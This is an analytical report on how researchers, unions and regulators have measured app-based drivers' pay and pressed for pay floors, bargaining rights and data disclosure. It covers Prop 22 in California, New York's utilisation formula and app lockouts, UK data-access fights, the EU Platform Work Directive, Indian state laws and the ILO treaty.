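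Before the vote, two Berkeley economists estimated that these promises were worth $5.64 an hour. In *Prop 22 would lead to hourly earnings well above California's minimum wage*, the companies' campaign group, Protect App-Based Drivers & Services, cited a forecast of $25.61 to $27.58 after expenses and waiting. The estimates differed partly because $5.64 was the least a driver could legally receive, while the higher figures were forecasts of average earnings. The forecast, which Lyft funded, also assumed gross pay of $36 an hour, taken from a study of Seattle. Jacobs and Reich (2020), in *The Effects of Proposition 22 on Driver Earnings*, pointed out that Uber's own figures implied about $22 in California.

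Once the law was in force, Rideshare Drivers United set out to measure what drivers earned. Its president, Nicole Moore, told Mission Local, "The state doesn't have the data." From 1 November to 12 December 2021, 55 drivers ran an app called Driver's Seat Cooperative alongside Uber's or Lyft's. It logged when they accepted each ride, where they picked up and dropped off the passenger, and their total hours and miles. The data showed the union how long drivers waited and how far they drove without a passenger, which screenshots of past trips don't show.

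The union's research partner, the National Equity Atlas, analysed more than 12,000 rides. McCullough, Dolber and colleagues (2022) borrowed their method from Berkeley and compared drivers' pay with what employees would receive. They put median net pay at $6.20 an hour, a figure that Rideshare Drivers United's *Driver-Led Prop 22 Pay Study* (2022) calls an average.

#### How the figure is built

The calculation starts from gross pay of about $26.30 an hour. This figure seems to cover all the hours drivers worked, including standby time, because waiting is not among the later deductions. Dayen writes in The American Prospect that the study then subtracted $20.10 for driving expenses, the employer's share of payroll taxes, unemployment insurance, paid leave and workers' compensation.

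The $20.10 can be roughly split using Berkeley's later finding that California passenger drivers covered about 24.2 miles per working hour. At 56 cents a mile, the rate the US tax authority allowed for business driving in 2021, those miles cost $13.55, which leaves about $6.55 for taxes and benefits. On these assumptions, the $6.20 changes as follows.

| Change to the calculation | Net pay per hour |
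|---|---|
| None | $6.20 |
| Subtract the cost of the cheapest health plan ($2.80) | $3.40 |
| Count only engaged hours, if a third of the time is standby | $9.30 |
| Cost the driving at 30 cents a mile | about $12.50 |
| Leave out taxes and employee benefits | about $12.75 |
| Make both of the last two changes | about $19 |

The union and its critics could therefore agree on every ride and still disagree about whether a driver earned $6 or $19 an hour.

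The mileage rate depends on why the driver owns the car. The companies argue that drivers would own a car anyway, so only fuel, maintenance and similar running costs should count. That is reasonable for someone who drives a few hours a week, but less so for people who wear out a car by driving for Uber, and they provide most of the service. In Berkeley's data, drivers who worked at least 20 hours a week completed 79% of passenger trips.

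The $6.20 figure deducts the value of employee benefits such as paid leave. This is fair in a comparison with an employee's minimum wage, because an employee gets those benefits on top of the wage. But drivers never pay a bill for paid leave, so $6.20 is not their take-home pay. *Rideshare Drivers Prop 22 Pay Study!* (Sandness, 2022), a piece for the union, still presents it as what "we only make". Some of the deduction should stay even without the comparison, since contractors do pay the employer's share of payroll tax.

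The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers, objected to the benefits deduction in *Harry calls BS on Study that says Uber Drivers Earn $6.20* and complained that the survey had only 21 participants, all from an organisation campaigning against the law. The other accounts give 55 participants, so the pay estimate may be based on a smaller group than the ride count. Either number is small for a state with more than a million app workers. Capital & Main's *How Millions of Gig Workers Could Be Impacted* reports that Brian Dolber, one of the study's authors, was also an organiser for the union.

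Lyft called the survey flawed and said drivers would not keep choosing the work if the findings were true. That argument is weak because people can stay in a badly paid job for lack of a better one. Uber cited median gross earnings of more than $30 an hour. If that figure excluded standby time and drivers spent a third of their hours waiting, it comes to about $20 per logged-in hour, less than the union's starting figure.

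#### Berkeley's larger sample

*Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) used records from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their trips and earnings. The records covered 52,370 trips by 1,088 drivers and couriers in January 2022, a month after the union finished collecting its own data. The paper shows each step of the calculation.

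| Median California passenger driver, per hour | With tips | Without tips |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay, engaged time only | $35.62 | $32.22 |
| Gross pay, standby time included | $24.07 | $21.61 |
| After driving costs | $9.09 | $7.12 |
| After taxes and missing benefits | $7.63 | $5.97 |

The union's $6.20 falls between the two figures in the last row. This is good support for the union's result because the data came from a different and larger group of drivers. It does not test the method, which the union's study borrowed from Berkeley. The intermediate figures also differ. Taxes and benefits reduce pay by only $1.46 here, compared with the $6.55 estimated above for the union's study, so either the union valued them more highly or its drivers covered more miles.

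Jacobs and colleagues warn that Gridwise users may earn more than other drivers. They also found that only 5% of Uber drivers received a top-up to reach Proposition 22's minimum, compared with nearly half of Uber Eats couriers. The guarantee was therefore too low to affect most passenger drivers' pay, and Proposition 22 did not necessarily cause their low earnings. California passenger drivers earned less than those in Boston, Chicago and Seattle, but those cities also differ in other ways.

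The industry's later pay figures are closer to the union's than they first appear. BRG (2025), a consultancy study published by the companies' coalition, reports that California drivers and couriers averaged $37.40 per engaged hour in 2023, including tips. If they spent 30% of their time on standby, as Berkeley's passenger drivers did, they made about $26.20 per hour worked, including standby. That is almost exactly the union's starting figure, though the match is partly luck because the years and the mix of workers differ. Still, the two sides disagree much more about what to subtract from the apps' pay than about the pay itself.

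#### What the study changed

The union wanted to overturn Proposition 22 and stop it from spreading to other states. It has not overturned the measure, which the California Supreme Court upheld in 2024 and the legislature can amend only with a seven-eighths majority. The state treasurer updates the per-mile payment every year and set it at 37 cents for 2026 (California State Treasurer's Office's *Treasurer Fiona Ma, CPA, Publishes Annual Adjustment of the Per-Mile Compensation Rate* (2025)).

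The Markup's *California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law* (2024) found that the state was doing little to help workers who did not get even the pay the law promised. Pooled records might help show whether the companies had complied, but Gridwise's were not precise enough to do so. Jacobs and colleagues suspect from drivers' screenshots that many drivers cannot tell either.

Outside California, the study has mostly served as a warning. Its effect on any other state's law is hard to trace, but its figure is still cited. Fong (2026) cites it in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, then applies Moore's rule that drivers keep about a quarter of gross pay to a national figure from Gridwise and gets $5.48 an hour. Because the rule comes from California, this result is an extrapolation rather than a second measurement.

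### New York City's minimum pay rule

New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates app cars as well as taxis, asked two economists to design a pay standard. They had data from both Uber and Lyft, so they did not need volunteers. In *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-based Drivers*, Parrott and Reich (2018) found that the median driver grossed $22.35 an hour and kept $13.70 after expenses. About 85% of drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour, the amount a contractor needed to match the city's $15 minimum wage for employees.

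The commission adopted a minimum pay standard in December 2018, and it took effect on 1 February 2019 (Parrott, Reich and colleagues, in *The New York City App-based Driver Pay Standard*). Berkeley's Michael Reich helped produce both the disputed forecast in California and the law in New York. He counted waiting time and full driving costs in much the same way in both places, but in New York a regulator had requested the analysis.

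#### The formula

*Minimum Earnings Regulation and the Stability of Marketplaces*, a study of the rule's effects, gives the original formula for a standard trip:

minimum pay = ($0.287 × minutes + $0.631 × miles) ÷ utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of logged-in time that a company's drivers spend with a passenger in the car. The drive to the pickup counts as idle time.

For the five-mile, 20-minute trip used earlier for London, the time is worth $5.74 and the distance about $3.16, for a total of $8.90. Oversharing's *A simple, brilliant formula for paying Uber drivers more* reports that in 2017 Uber and Lyft had utilisation rates of 58%, Via 70% and Juno, another app, 50%. Dividing $8.90 by 58% gives minimum pay of $15.34 for an Uber or Lyft driver. The minimum would be about $12.70 at Via and about $17.80 at Juno. By 2024, cost-of-living increases had raised pay for a typical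 trip by about 21%, which would bring the $15.34 to around $18.50.

Dividing by the utilisation rate makes companies pay for standby time without tracking each driver's waits. At a 58% rate, an average driver carries passengers for 34.8 minutes in an hour and earns 49.5 cents for each of those minutes. At 50%, the driver carries them for 30 minutes and earns 57.4 cents a minute. Either way, the driver earns $17.22 for the hour, before the mileage payment that covers the car. A company that takes on more drivers than it has work for therefore has to pay more per trip.

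The guarantee holds only on average, so an unlucky driver can still earn less than the minimum wage. A driver who has passengers for 24 minutes of an hour (40%), when the company-wide average is 58%, earns $11.88 for that hour.

Drivers' average gross pay rose by 8.8%, from about $28 to more than $30 an hour, between June 2018 and June 2019, according to Equitable Growth's *New evidence on the success of gig-worker pay standards for ride-hail drivers*. The timing fits New York City's new pay rule, but a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes. Parrott and Reich, who had designed the policy, also helped to evaluate it. Their later report, *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020), used trip and driver records that the city supplied without names.

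Drivers' groups can use the city's records too. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance commissioned the UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023), which examined pay and fares in selected months from 2019 to 2022 using trip records the commission publishes. The alliance therefore did not have to recruit drivers to share data or persuade anyone that its sample was typical.

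#### The lockouts

A company can raise its utilisation rate by finding more passengers or by keeping idle drivers off the app. Suppose its drivers are logged in for 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 580 of them. If the company locks drivers out for 100 of the idle hours, the same 580 hours of trips make up 64% of logged-in time, up from 58%. The minimum for the five-mile trip falls from $15.34 to $13.81. Across all trips, the company's minimum payment for drivers' time falls by 10%, from $17,220 to $15,498.

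The drivers still average $17.22 for each hour logged in. But a driver who is out for ten hours and locked out for one makes $155 before the mileage payment, or $15.50 an hour. Lockouts make drivers wait unpaid again, which the formula was supposed to prevent.

The Rideshare Guy, who supports New York's minimum, noted in his 2022 critique of the California study that New York drivers could no longer log in wherever and whenever they wanted. In 2024 Uber and Lyft locked drivers out much more widely, often in the middle of a shift. Official trip records don't distinguish a driver who is locked out and waiting in the car from one who has gone home. Drivers' screenshots of the lockout messages could show the difference, so workers' own evidence was useful even in the city with the best official data. In 2025 the commission raised the minimum rates and restricted the companies' use of lockouts.

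The lockouts were a predictable response to the formula, and paying for standby time may require some limit on logins. If companies must pay for waiting but cannot control how many people wait, their costs have no upper limit. The regulator has to decide whether drivers learn about a login limit before they leave home or after they have started work.

### How other places chose their numbers

In 2020, Seattle had two studies of driver pay to choose from. They put gross pay at about $23 an hour when both counted standby time in the usual way. But Parrott and Reich, who surveyed drivers, estimated net pay at $11.43 an hour, while a Cornell team using Uber and Lyft data estimated it at $23.25. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to expenses, which Cornell put at 19 cents a mile and Parrott and Reich at 55 cents. The council in effect settled the dispute by adopting a pay standard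 that covered standby time and the full cost of a vehicle. In 2023, a state law replaced that standard with a minimum of 64 cents a minute and $1.50 a mile in Seattle.

Minnesota's governor vetoed a pay standard for drivers in 2023 because it did not rest on a proper analysis of what they should earn. The state then commissioned a study from Parrott and Reich, who found that drivers made a median of $33.13 per engaged hour but only $13.63 per working hour after expenses. Minnesota enacted a pay floor in 2024. The study addressed the governor's objection, but he was also under pressure because Minneapolis had already passed its own standard.

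Uber and Lyft threatened to leave Minneapolis over that standard. NELP's *The Bully's Playbook* (2024), a report by a workers' rights group, lists threats to withdraw and hoarding data among the companies' usual tactics. Uber did supply some of its own records for HR&Advisors' *Rideshare Driver Earnings Benchmarking Study* (2025), which it commissioned to inform debates over regulation in Chicago, Philadelphia and Portland. The study may be accurate, but outsiders cannot repeat it without the same records.

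New York City calculated that restaurant couriers earned an average of $5.39 an hour before tips. It introduced a minimum pay rate for them in December 2023, and by April 2024 that minimum was $19.56 an hour.

### The right to bargain

Officials set the pay under a wage floor. Since 2024, some American unions have instead pursued state laws that let drivers negotiate with all the companies at once while remaining independent contractors.

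#### Massachusetts

Massachusetts voters approved such a law in November 2024. On 22 May 2026 the state certified the App Drivers Union, a joint project of two large unions, as the representative of all ride-hailing drivers in the state, about 70,000 by the campaign's count. The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Certification of Exclusive Bargaining Representative* (2026) names five companies, including Uber and Lyft. The union needed support from 25% of active drivers, and no rival came forward within the seven-day waiting period. There was no election, so the union has not yet shown that most drivers want it.

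Uber said it would work with the union to keep "driver flexibility and hard-won benefits" as the basis for any progress, and Lyft also said it would engage (Fortune (2026)). The talks cover pay, benefits and other conditions. The department's guide, *Rideshare Driver Unionization*, describes the next steps.

- If there is no agreement after 180 days, either side can ask for a mediator. That date was 18 November 2026.
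- If mediation fails for 30 days, either side can ask for arbitrators to decide the terms.
- Before arbitration starts, drivers vote on whether to go ahead with it or remove the union.
- If the two sides do agree, drivers vote on the deal, and the state must then approve it.

Only drivers with at least 100 trips in the previous quarter, or about eight a week, can vote. Arbitration gives the companies a reason to settle, because they cannot refuse to agree indefinitely. But the union has to risk its existence to reach arbitration. The ballot has no option for drivers who want neither arbitration nor the loss of their union. No agreement appears to be public, and mid-December is the earliest that arbitration can be requested.

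#### California

California's law, AB 1340, followed in October 2025. Ding and Nguyễn (2025), in *Gavin Newsom reaches deal with Uber and Lyft*, reported the agreement that allowed it to pass, which also gave the companies cheaper insurance requirements. The unions behind the law say it covers 800,000 drivers. It leaves Proposition 22 in place, so drivers would bargain as contractors. No certified union or contract seems to have been announced in California.

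Some drivers doubt that the law will raise their pay. Richmond Confidential's *California Uber and Lyft drivers can unionize under new law* (2025) interviewed one who struggled to make ends meet while working six or seven days a week, and also cited Berkeley's pay figures of $5.97 and $7.63. The pay studies had not removed Proposition 22, but they gave reporters a baseline that any contract would have to improve on.

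#### What the companies must hand over

Both laws require companies to tell a state agency who their drivers are. Massachusetts needed a count of active drivers to check the union's 25% support, and it needs trip totals to decide who can vote. This disclosure solves a basic problem for organisers, since app drivers have no common workplace and only the companies know all their names.

A list of names does not include pay data, and to negotiate an hourly minimum the union needs to know how long drivers wait, how far they drive and how the companies split fares. Colorado drivers get most of this information in their monthly statements. In Massachusetts, the union will have to get it from the companies during the talks or collect it from members. One drivers' campaign there has already tried collecting it from drivers. Its 2023 report used Gridwise records to estimate net pay of $12.82 an hour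 with tips, counting all working time.

#### Should drivers bargain without employee status?

Fong asks whether unions that bargain for contractors are legitimising Uber's and Lyft's business model. Contractors have no federal right to a minimum wage, overtime or a safe workplace, so if a union negotiates a poor contract, drivers have no general minimum wage to fall back on. A company can also point to the contract as proof that drivers have a voice and do not need to be employees. Rideshare Drivers United has long argued for employee protections instead, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that most regular drivers would be better off with those protections.

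British Columbia took that route in 2023, when it changed its law to treat app workers as employees. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then unionised, and in April 2026 they won what Fong calls the first contract of its kind in North America.

Supporters of the contractor laws can reply that California tried employee status first, in 2019, and the companies spent $224 million to undo it within about a year. Three states, including Illinois in August 2026, have passed bargaining rights, which cover almost a million drivers by the campaigns' figures. The Massachusetts bargaining unit also covers the whole industry, so a company cannot undercut its rivals by staying out of the deal.

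Fong cites California's fast-food workers as a warning. Their union gave up its demand to hold chains such as McDonald's responsible for how their franchisees treat workers, and got a council representing both sides. The council has not met for over a year. But the same compromise raised the industry's minimum wage to $20 an hour, a better result than most app drivers have had from a decade of arguing over their employment status.

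Companies argue against employee status mainly on the grounds that it would reduce flexibility, and many drivers agree. The Rideshare Guy cited New York in predicting that employment would make the work far more restrictive, but drivers there are contractors. Companies locked them out of the apps because they had to pay for standby time. A Massachusetts contract that required pay for standby time would create the same incentive, so if the App Drivers Union wins it, the union will also have to negotiate who gets to log in.

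## What have drivers' groups won from lawmakers in the UK, the EU and India?

The EU has gone furthest with its Platform Work Directive, which requires app companies to explain their software to workers and to have humans decide dismissals. But only four of the 27 member states had written it into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Several Indian states, including Rajasthan, Karnataka, Bihar and Jharkhand, have passed narrower laws. British drivers' groups have persuaded London's politicians to ask for the companies' data, but the politicians still have no power to demand it.

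### "Dying for data" and the £1.9 billion

In autumn 2024, when Uber's London licence was due for renewal, Worker Info Exchange published "Dying for data", a report estimating that Britain's delivery and private hire apps were depriving workers of £1.9 billion in wages. According to TaxiPoint's *Ridehail firms like Uber should publish data to highlight unpaid mileage*, the group also estimated that workers in the industry drove 5.1 billion miles a year, 2 billion of them unpaid while looking for jobs.

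The wage figure follows from the mileage if vehicles average 12 miles an hour between jobs. At that speed, 2 billion miles take about 167 million hours, worth £1.9 billion at the 2024 minimum wage of £11.44 an hour. At 20 miles an hour, the total is only £1.1 billion. Worker Info Exchange may have calculated its figure differently, but any estimate that starts from mileage needs an assumption about speed.

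British law compares a worker's total pay with their total working hours, so multiplying unpaid hours by the minimum wage also doesn't give the amount a company owes. At the £11.44 minimum, four hours of waiting would come to £45.76. But a driver who waits for four hours of a ten-hour shift and makes £125 after costs has earned £12.50 an hour and has no minimum wage claim. If the driver made only £90, the company would owe £24.40. Drivers in the Oxford audit averaged more than £11.44 per logged-in hour before costs, so whether they fell below the minimum depends on what they spent on their cars.

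A national total also depends on what counts as waiting. Tribunals have not accepted that drivers are working for one app while they are available on others, and two apps may each record the same idle hour. Uber made a similar point in its reply.

The group's claim about time has better support than its claim about money. *Gig economy drivers are being robbed of £2bn in wages* quotes the group's finding that companies pay workers for as little as four to six hours in every ten. After dynamic pricing began, the Oxford drivers spent 53% of their logged-in time on pickups and trips, which falls within that range.

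### Why London can't demand the data

Worker Info Exchange wanted the Transport Secretary, the Mayor of London and Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's private hire operators, to make data sharing a condition of Uber's new licence. It pointed to New York, Chicago, Seattle and California, where regulators use journey data to enforce transport, safety and employment laws. Such data can also help a city cap the number of vehicles or tax companies that keep too many idle. ADCU endorsed Worker Info Exchange's report and also asked for caps and workers' rights as licence conditions. The Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, which represents the black-cab drivers who compete with Uber, also backed data sharing.

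The elected London Assembly took up part of the idea on 5 December 2024, when it unanimously passed the motion *Private Hire Vehicle Drivers* (2024). The motion called on the Mayor to request journey data from operators and to ask the government for a law requiring operators to provide it. It cites the needs of transport planners and a recent tribunal ruling against Bolt but does not mention Worker Info Exchange, so the group's influence is plausible but hard to trace.

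The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, replied almost six months later that TfL cannot enforce employment law, although it can consider a tribunal's finding when deciding whether an operator is fit to hold a licence (Mayor of London, *London Assembly (Plenary) Meeting 05 December 2024*, 2025). TfL can impose licence conditions only for its regulatory functions and for safety, and he said any duty to share data would need a public safety justification. Existing data sharing was voluntary. He asked TfL to explore what data operators might provide and what powers it could seek.

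On that reading of the law, the most useful part of "Dying for data" was its argument about tired drivers, not its £1.9 billion figure. The report claimed that Uber applied weaker fatigue standards in the UK than in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Records of drivers' hours would help TfL check for dangerous shifts and would also show how long drivers wait without pay.

TfL has since asked MPs for an explicit power to require data from taxi and private hire operators, as TaxiPoint's *TfL urges mandatory data sharing powers in latest evidence to MPs* reports. A planned taxi and private hire bill could provide this power. Ministers intend to let MPs examine a draft, which would create a single framework for England and a national database, according to the Transport Committee's *Correspondence from the Minister for Local Transport, Department for Transport* (2026). Drivers' groups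 have an interest in which data it covers. Journey data would help TfL plan roads, but a pay rule like New York's also needs data on drivers' pay and logged-in hours. Elly Baker, who proposed the Assembly's motion, has also called for data on working hours and the number of active drivers.

### The TUC's call to ban dynamic pay

In May 2026 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, went beyond asking for transparency and called for an end to dynamic pay. It complained that pay was losing its connection with time, skill and effort (Partington, 2026, *Dynamic pay on platforms such as Uber should be banned, says TUC*). The TUC also wants faster reform of employment status and a right for unions to pool workers' data. The right to pool data would let a union carry out an audit without relying on hundreds of individual access requests.

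Sharp's report behind the campaign, *The human price of dynamic pay*, draws on interviews with 11 workers and on the Oxford audit. Mehmet, who has driven for Uber in London for almost nine years, said he was now offered £6 or £7 for journeys that could once have earned him £15. He had a heart attack the day after a slow shift when he worried about missing his target. His account shows how much stress uncertain pay can cause, though one case can't establish that it caused his heart attack.

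Another driver, Khurram, gave two examples of bad offers: £90 for a 240-mile return journey between Heathrow and Birmingham, and £22 for a 31-mile round trip from Mayfair to Heathrow. At Uber's published example rates, a driver would have received roughly £123 for the first and £21 for the second after Uber's 25%, assuming the passenger travelled one way and the rides took two and a half hours and one hour. The Birmingham offer was therefore much worse than a driver would have received under the old system, but the Mayfair offer was slightly better. Khurram seems to object to the Mayfair job mainly because of the fuel, the time and the unpaid drive back, and fixed rates would not solve those problems.

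The Oxford audit only partly supports Sharp's statement that take rates "increased substantially". The median rate rose from 25% to 29%, but the mean did not change. Sharp also treats the gap between drivers who gained and drivers who lost as a sign of personalised pay, but the audit did not test whether pay was personalised.

The proposed ban also needs a tighter definition of dynamic pay. Sharp defines it as variable pay that an algorithm sets, possibly for each individual, including variable commission. That definition would also cover Uber's old surge multiplier, which was variable and automatic, and drivers generally liked earning more at busy times. A ban on variable commission would be easier to draft. It would let drivers check their pay again, but it would not shorten their waits, which accounted for most of the fall in hourly earnings that the audit found.

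The TUC argues that unions cannot bargain when there is no wage rate to negotiate. This is a good argument for including some fixed element in the pay system, but New York has done that without banning variable fares, by setting minimum pay for each trip.

The government's existing programme addresses some of the TUC's concerns but not how apps calculate pay. In its Plan to Make Work Pay, the government promises to move towards a single employment status for workers and employees. Legislation that Parliament approved in December 2025 gives unions a right to contact workers at their workplaces, including digitally.

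### Britain's looser rules on automated decisions

Parliament has changed the law on automated decisions in the companies' favour. The UK's version of Article 22 allowed solely automated decisions only in limited cases. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that took effect in February 2026. A company can now usually make such decisions if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate business interests.

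In return, the company must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. If software alone suspended a driver for suspected fraud, the driver could argue under the old rules that Uber had no right to leave the decision to software. Now the driver will more often have to argue that Uber did not offer a proper review afterwards.

The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, including health, ethnicity, trade union membership and biometric data that identifies someone. A courier suspended by facial-recognition software, as Pa Edrissa Manjang believed he had been, may therefore have more protection than a driver suspended because their trips looked suspicious.

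The Act also limits access requests to what a company can find through a reasonable and proportionate search. Ministers said this put existing case law into statute. The limit should not greatly affect pay audits, because Uber already exports tables of trip and payment records, but it could make internal messages about a dismissal harder to get.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. It presumes that people are employees if an app controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Its chapter on algorithmic management also protects the self-employed, so a driver can use most of the rights in that chapter without first winning a case about employment status.

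The duty to disclose covers systems that monitor workers and systems that make or support decisions about them.

| Who receives it | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| Each worker | By the first working day, a written account of the systems in use, the kinds of data and decisions involved, the main factors and their relative importance |
| Workers' representatives | Fuller details of all relevant systems, before the company introduces or changes them and whenever the representatives ask, plus the company's assessment of the risks to workers' data |
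| National authorities | The same details on request, and regular information on how many people work through the app and on what terms |

Labour and social protection authorities can ask companies to clarify what they report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements*.

Under the directive, Uber should have to tell drivers whether the probability of a cancellation affects an offer, and whether it counts for more than distance. The directive does not require Uber to publish the formula or show the passenger's fare for each trip. Workers get a right to take their data elsewhere, with free tools for doing so, and can have the company send it directly to someone they choose. A union could use this right to collect records, though unions and companies may still argue over whether passengers' fares count as drivers' data.

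Only a human may restrict, suspend or close an account, or make any other equally harmful decision about the worker. This rule would therefore prohibit the temporary suspensions for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million, even if a human reviewed them later. The company must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company must give a reasoned reply within two weeks.

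The right to an explanation extends to decisions that software only supports. One of the dismissed drivers in Amsterdam lost because the right did not cover such decisions. Uber would now have to explain its software even if it had interviewed the driver.

Apps may never process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, collect data when workers are not working or offering to work, or use data to predict whether workers will join a union. Technologists found that the Foodinho app sent out couriers' locations outside working hours, a practice the second ban covers.

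#### What representatives can demand

At least every two years, companies must assess how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives must take part and receive the results. The assessment could show things that outside auditors struggle to establish, such as whether women receive worse offers, because the company has every worker's records and not just those of volunteers. But the company runs the assessment itself, so unions will want to see how it chose what to measure.

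Companies must also consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems. The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice, and a company with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one within reasonable limits. Consultation does not give them a veto. Groups that represent self-employed drivers get the information but have no right to be consulted, so the right to consultation still depends on whether drivers are classed as employees.

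*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) adds that apps must give workers a private channel to communicate and organise. To show why consultation is needed, it cites a 2020 case from Bologna, where a court found that Deliveroo's software cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

#### What drivers' groups contributed

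Unions had a formal role from the start, because the EU treaties require the Commission to consult workers' and employers' organisations before proposing laws of this kind. It consulted them twice in 2021 and published its proposal that December. By then Italian unions had won the Bologna case and British drivers had won their first rulings in Amsterdam. The cases gave lawmakers examples of the problems the directive addresses, but it is difficult to credit any single clause to them. The Oxford audit could not have influenced the directive, since it appeared eight months after the EU adopted it.

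Some groups want more than the directive provides. In Privacy International's January 2025 open letter, *Time to deliver answers*, twelve organisations, including the TUC and Worker Info Exchange, asked Deliveroo, Just Eat Takeaway and Uber for a public register of their algorithms and an explanation with every algorithmic decision. They also asked the companies to let workers and public interest groups test the software. Testers would be able to change one input at a time and see the effect, which they can't do with records of past trips.

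### Who met the deadline?

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia adopted laws to carry out the directive on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, listed all but Lithuania. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive.

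Czechia had published a draft law whose main provisions were due to start on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). France's labour minister had admitted his country would be late. Germany had not published a draft, even though the Bundesrat, which represents its states, had called for a bill in September. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) says the government is considering whether to make apps employ workers directly instead of through subcontractors.

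The delay matters because an EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. A driver in Berlin cannot sue Uber for breaching the directive, and has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law. The Commission can take late governments to court, but such cases take years. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws.

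### The digital omnibus and access requests

While member states were still passing laws to implement the directive, the Commission proposed to narrow the right of access to personal data, which had made the British pay audits possible. Its "digital omnibus" of 19 November 2025, a package of changes to several digital laws, would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies could also show more easily that a request is excessive, because they would need only reasonable grounds for believing it is. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before the proposal can become law.

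The EU Court of Justice has been less strict about why people request their data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a German patient wanted a free copy of his dental records because he suspected poor treatment and was considering a claim. The court ruled that he did not have to give a reason and that the first copy was free even if his purpose had nothing to do with data protection.

The court limited the right to request personal data in *Brillen Rottler* (2026), accepting that even a first request can be abusive. The company has to prove an abusive intention, such as creating a dispute in order to claim compensation. In this case, a man had signed up for an optician's newsletter, demanded his data 13 days later and sought €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician said the man did this routinely.

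Drivers who want to know what Uber paid them, and why, are not doing that. But a company could use the Commission's wording against them, because drivers who contribute to an audit sign a document saying that the data is for advocacy and research. The drivers could answer that software uses their personal data to set their pay, so checking their pay also checks how the company uses that data. This is a strong argument, but a court would have to accept it.

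Delay could damage an audit as much as refusal. An audit like Oxford's needs hundreds of replies, and a group can't easily go to court over each one. If Uber refused only the drivers who named a union or data group, the sample would also be less representative. The proposal would not change British law, so it threatens future audits in the EU more directly than those in the UK. Where governments have adopted the Platform Work Directive, drivers could still use its separate right to transfer their data.

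The omnibus would also make automated decisions easier to defend, because a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision. That would help Uber answer the foundation's claim over dynamic pay, at least for decisions made after the change.

### India's surveys and state laws

Indian drivers' groups have relied more on questionnaires than on company records. The Indian Federation of App-based Transport Workers (IFAT) helped the workers' association PAIGAM and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania with *Prisoners on Wheels?* (2024), a survey of more than 10,000 drivers and couriers in eight cities. Of the cab drivers, 83% said they worked more than ten hours a day, and 43% said they made less than 500 rupees a day after costs.

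About a third of the cab drivers said the companies took 31% to 40% of the fare, although the official commission was around 20%. They may be right, since fees and taxes can push the total deduction above the official commission. But Colorado's drivers greatly overestimated Uber's share, so answers from memory are weak evidence of how much a company takes. Drivers can report their own hours more reliably. A survey can also reach people whose apps show them no useful pay history, though workers who answer a union-backed questionnaire may be unhappier than most.

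#### Rajasthan

Rajasthan passed India's first state law for app workers in July 2023, after a campaign by IFAT, MKSS (a rural workers' organisation) and a local app workers' union. MKSS had earlier helped win India's right to information law, and it brought its interest in public records to this campaign.

The law requires companies to give the state a list of their workers and pay a fee of up to 2% of each transaction into a welfare fund. A state-run system is supposed to record every payment to a worker and every fee. In principle, this would produce better pay data than any volunteer audit, because it would cover everyone. But the system is mainly meant to check that companies pay the fee, and it does not require them to explain how they calculate pay.

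Companies that break the law face fines of up to 500,000 rupees for a first offence and 5 million for later ones. But the government that passed the law lost power that December, and more than a year later its successor had not issued the rules needed to run the scheme, so drivers still had no working version of the payments register the law promised.

#### Karnataka

A 2025 law in the Indian state of Karnataka requires companies to tell workers how to get information about automated systems that affect their fares, earnings, ratings and access to work. Companies must also provide a human contact for questions, and give 14 days' notice and written reasons before dismissing someone, except in cases such as violence.

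The duty to explain is weaker than the EU's because it depends more on workers asking, and the law gives their representatives no comparable right to examine the software. Enforcement may be even weaker. Fines range from 5,000 to 100,000 rupees (less than £1,000), so a large company could find it cheaper to pay them than to explain its pay system. The rule on dismissals may help drivers sooner, since a driver can easily tell whether the company gave notice and a reason.

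### The ILO's treaty on platform work

In June 2026 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted the first international treaty on platform work. Governments, employers and unions vote at the conference, and a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Established union federations fill most of the workers' seats, so small drivers' unions such as ADCU have to influence the talks through larger allies.

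The draft that delegates negotiated in 2025 covered algorithms as well as pay and safety. Companies would have to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or affect their work, and let a human review decisions such as suspending an account or refusing payment. These rules resemble those in the EU directive, but could apply in countries with no such law.

Simet and Bacciarelli describe the treaty as a global minimum standard and want governments to ratify it quickly. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and ILO conventions normally take effect a year after a second country ratifies them.

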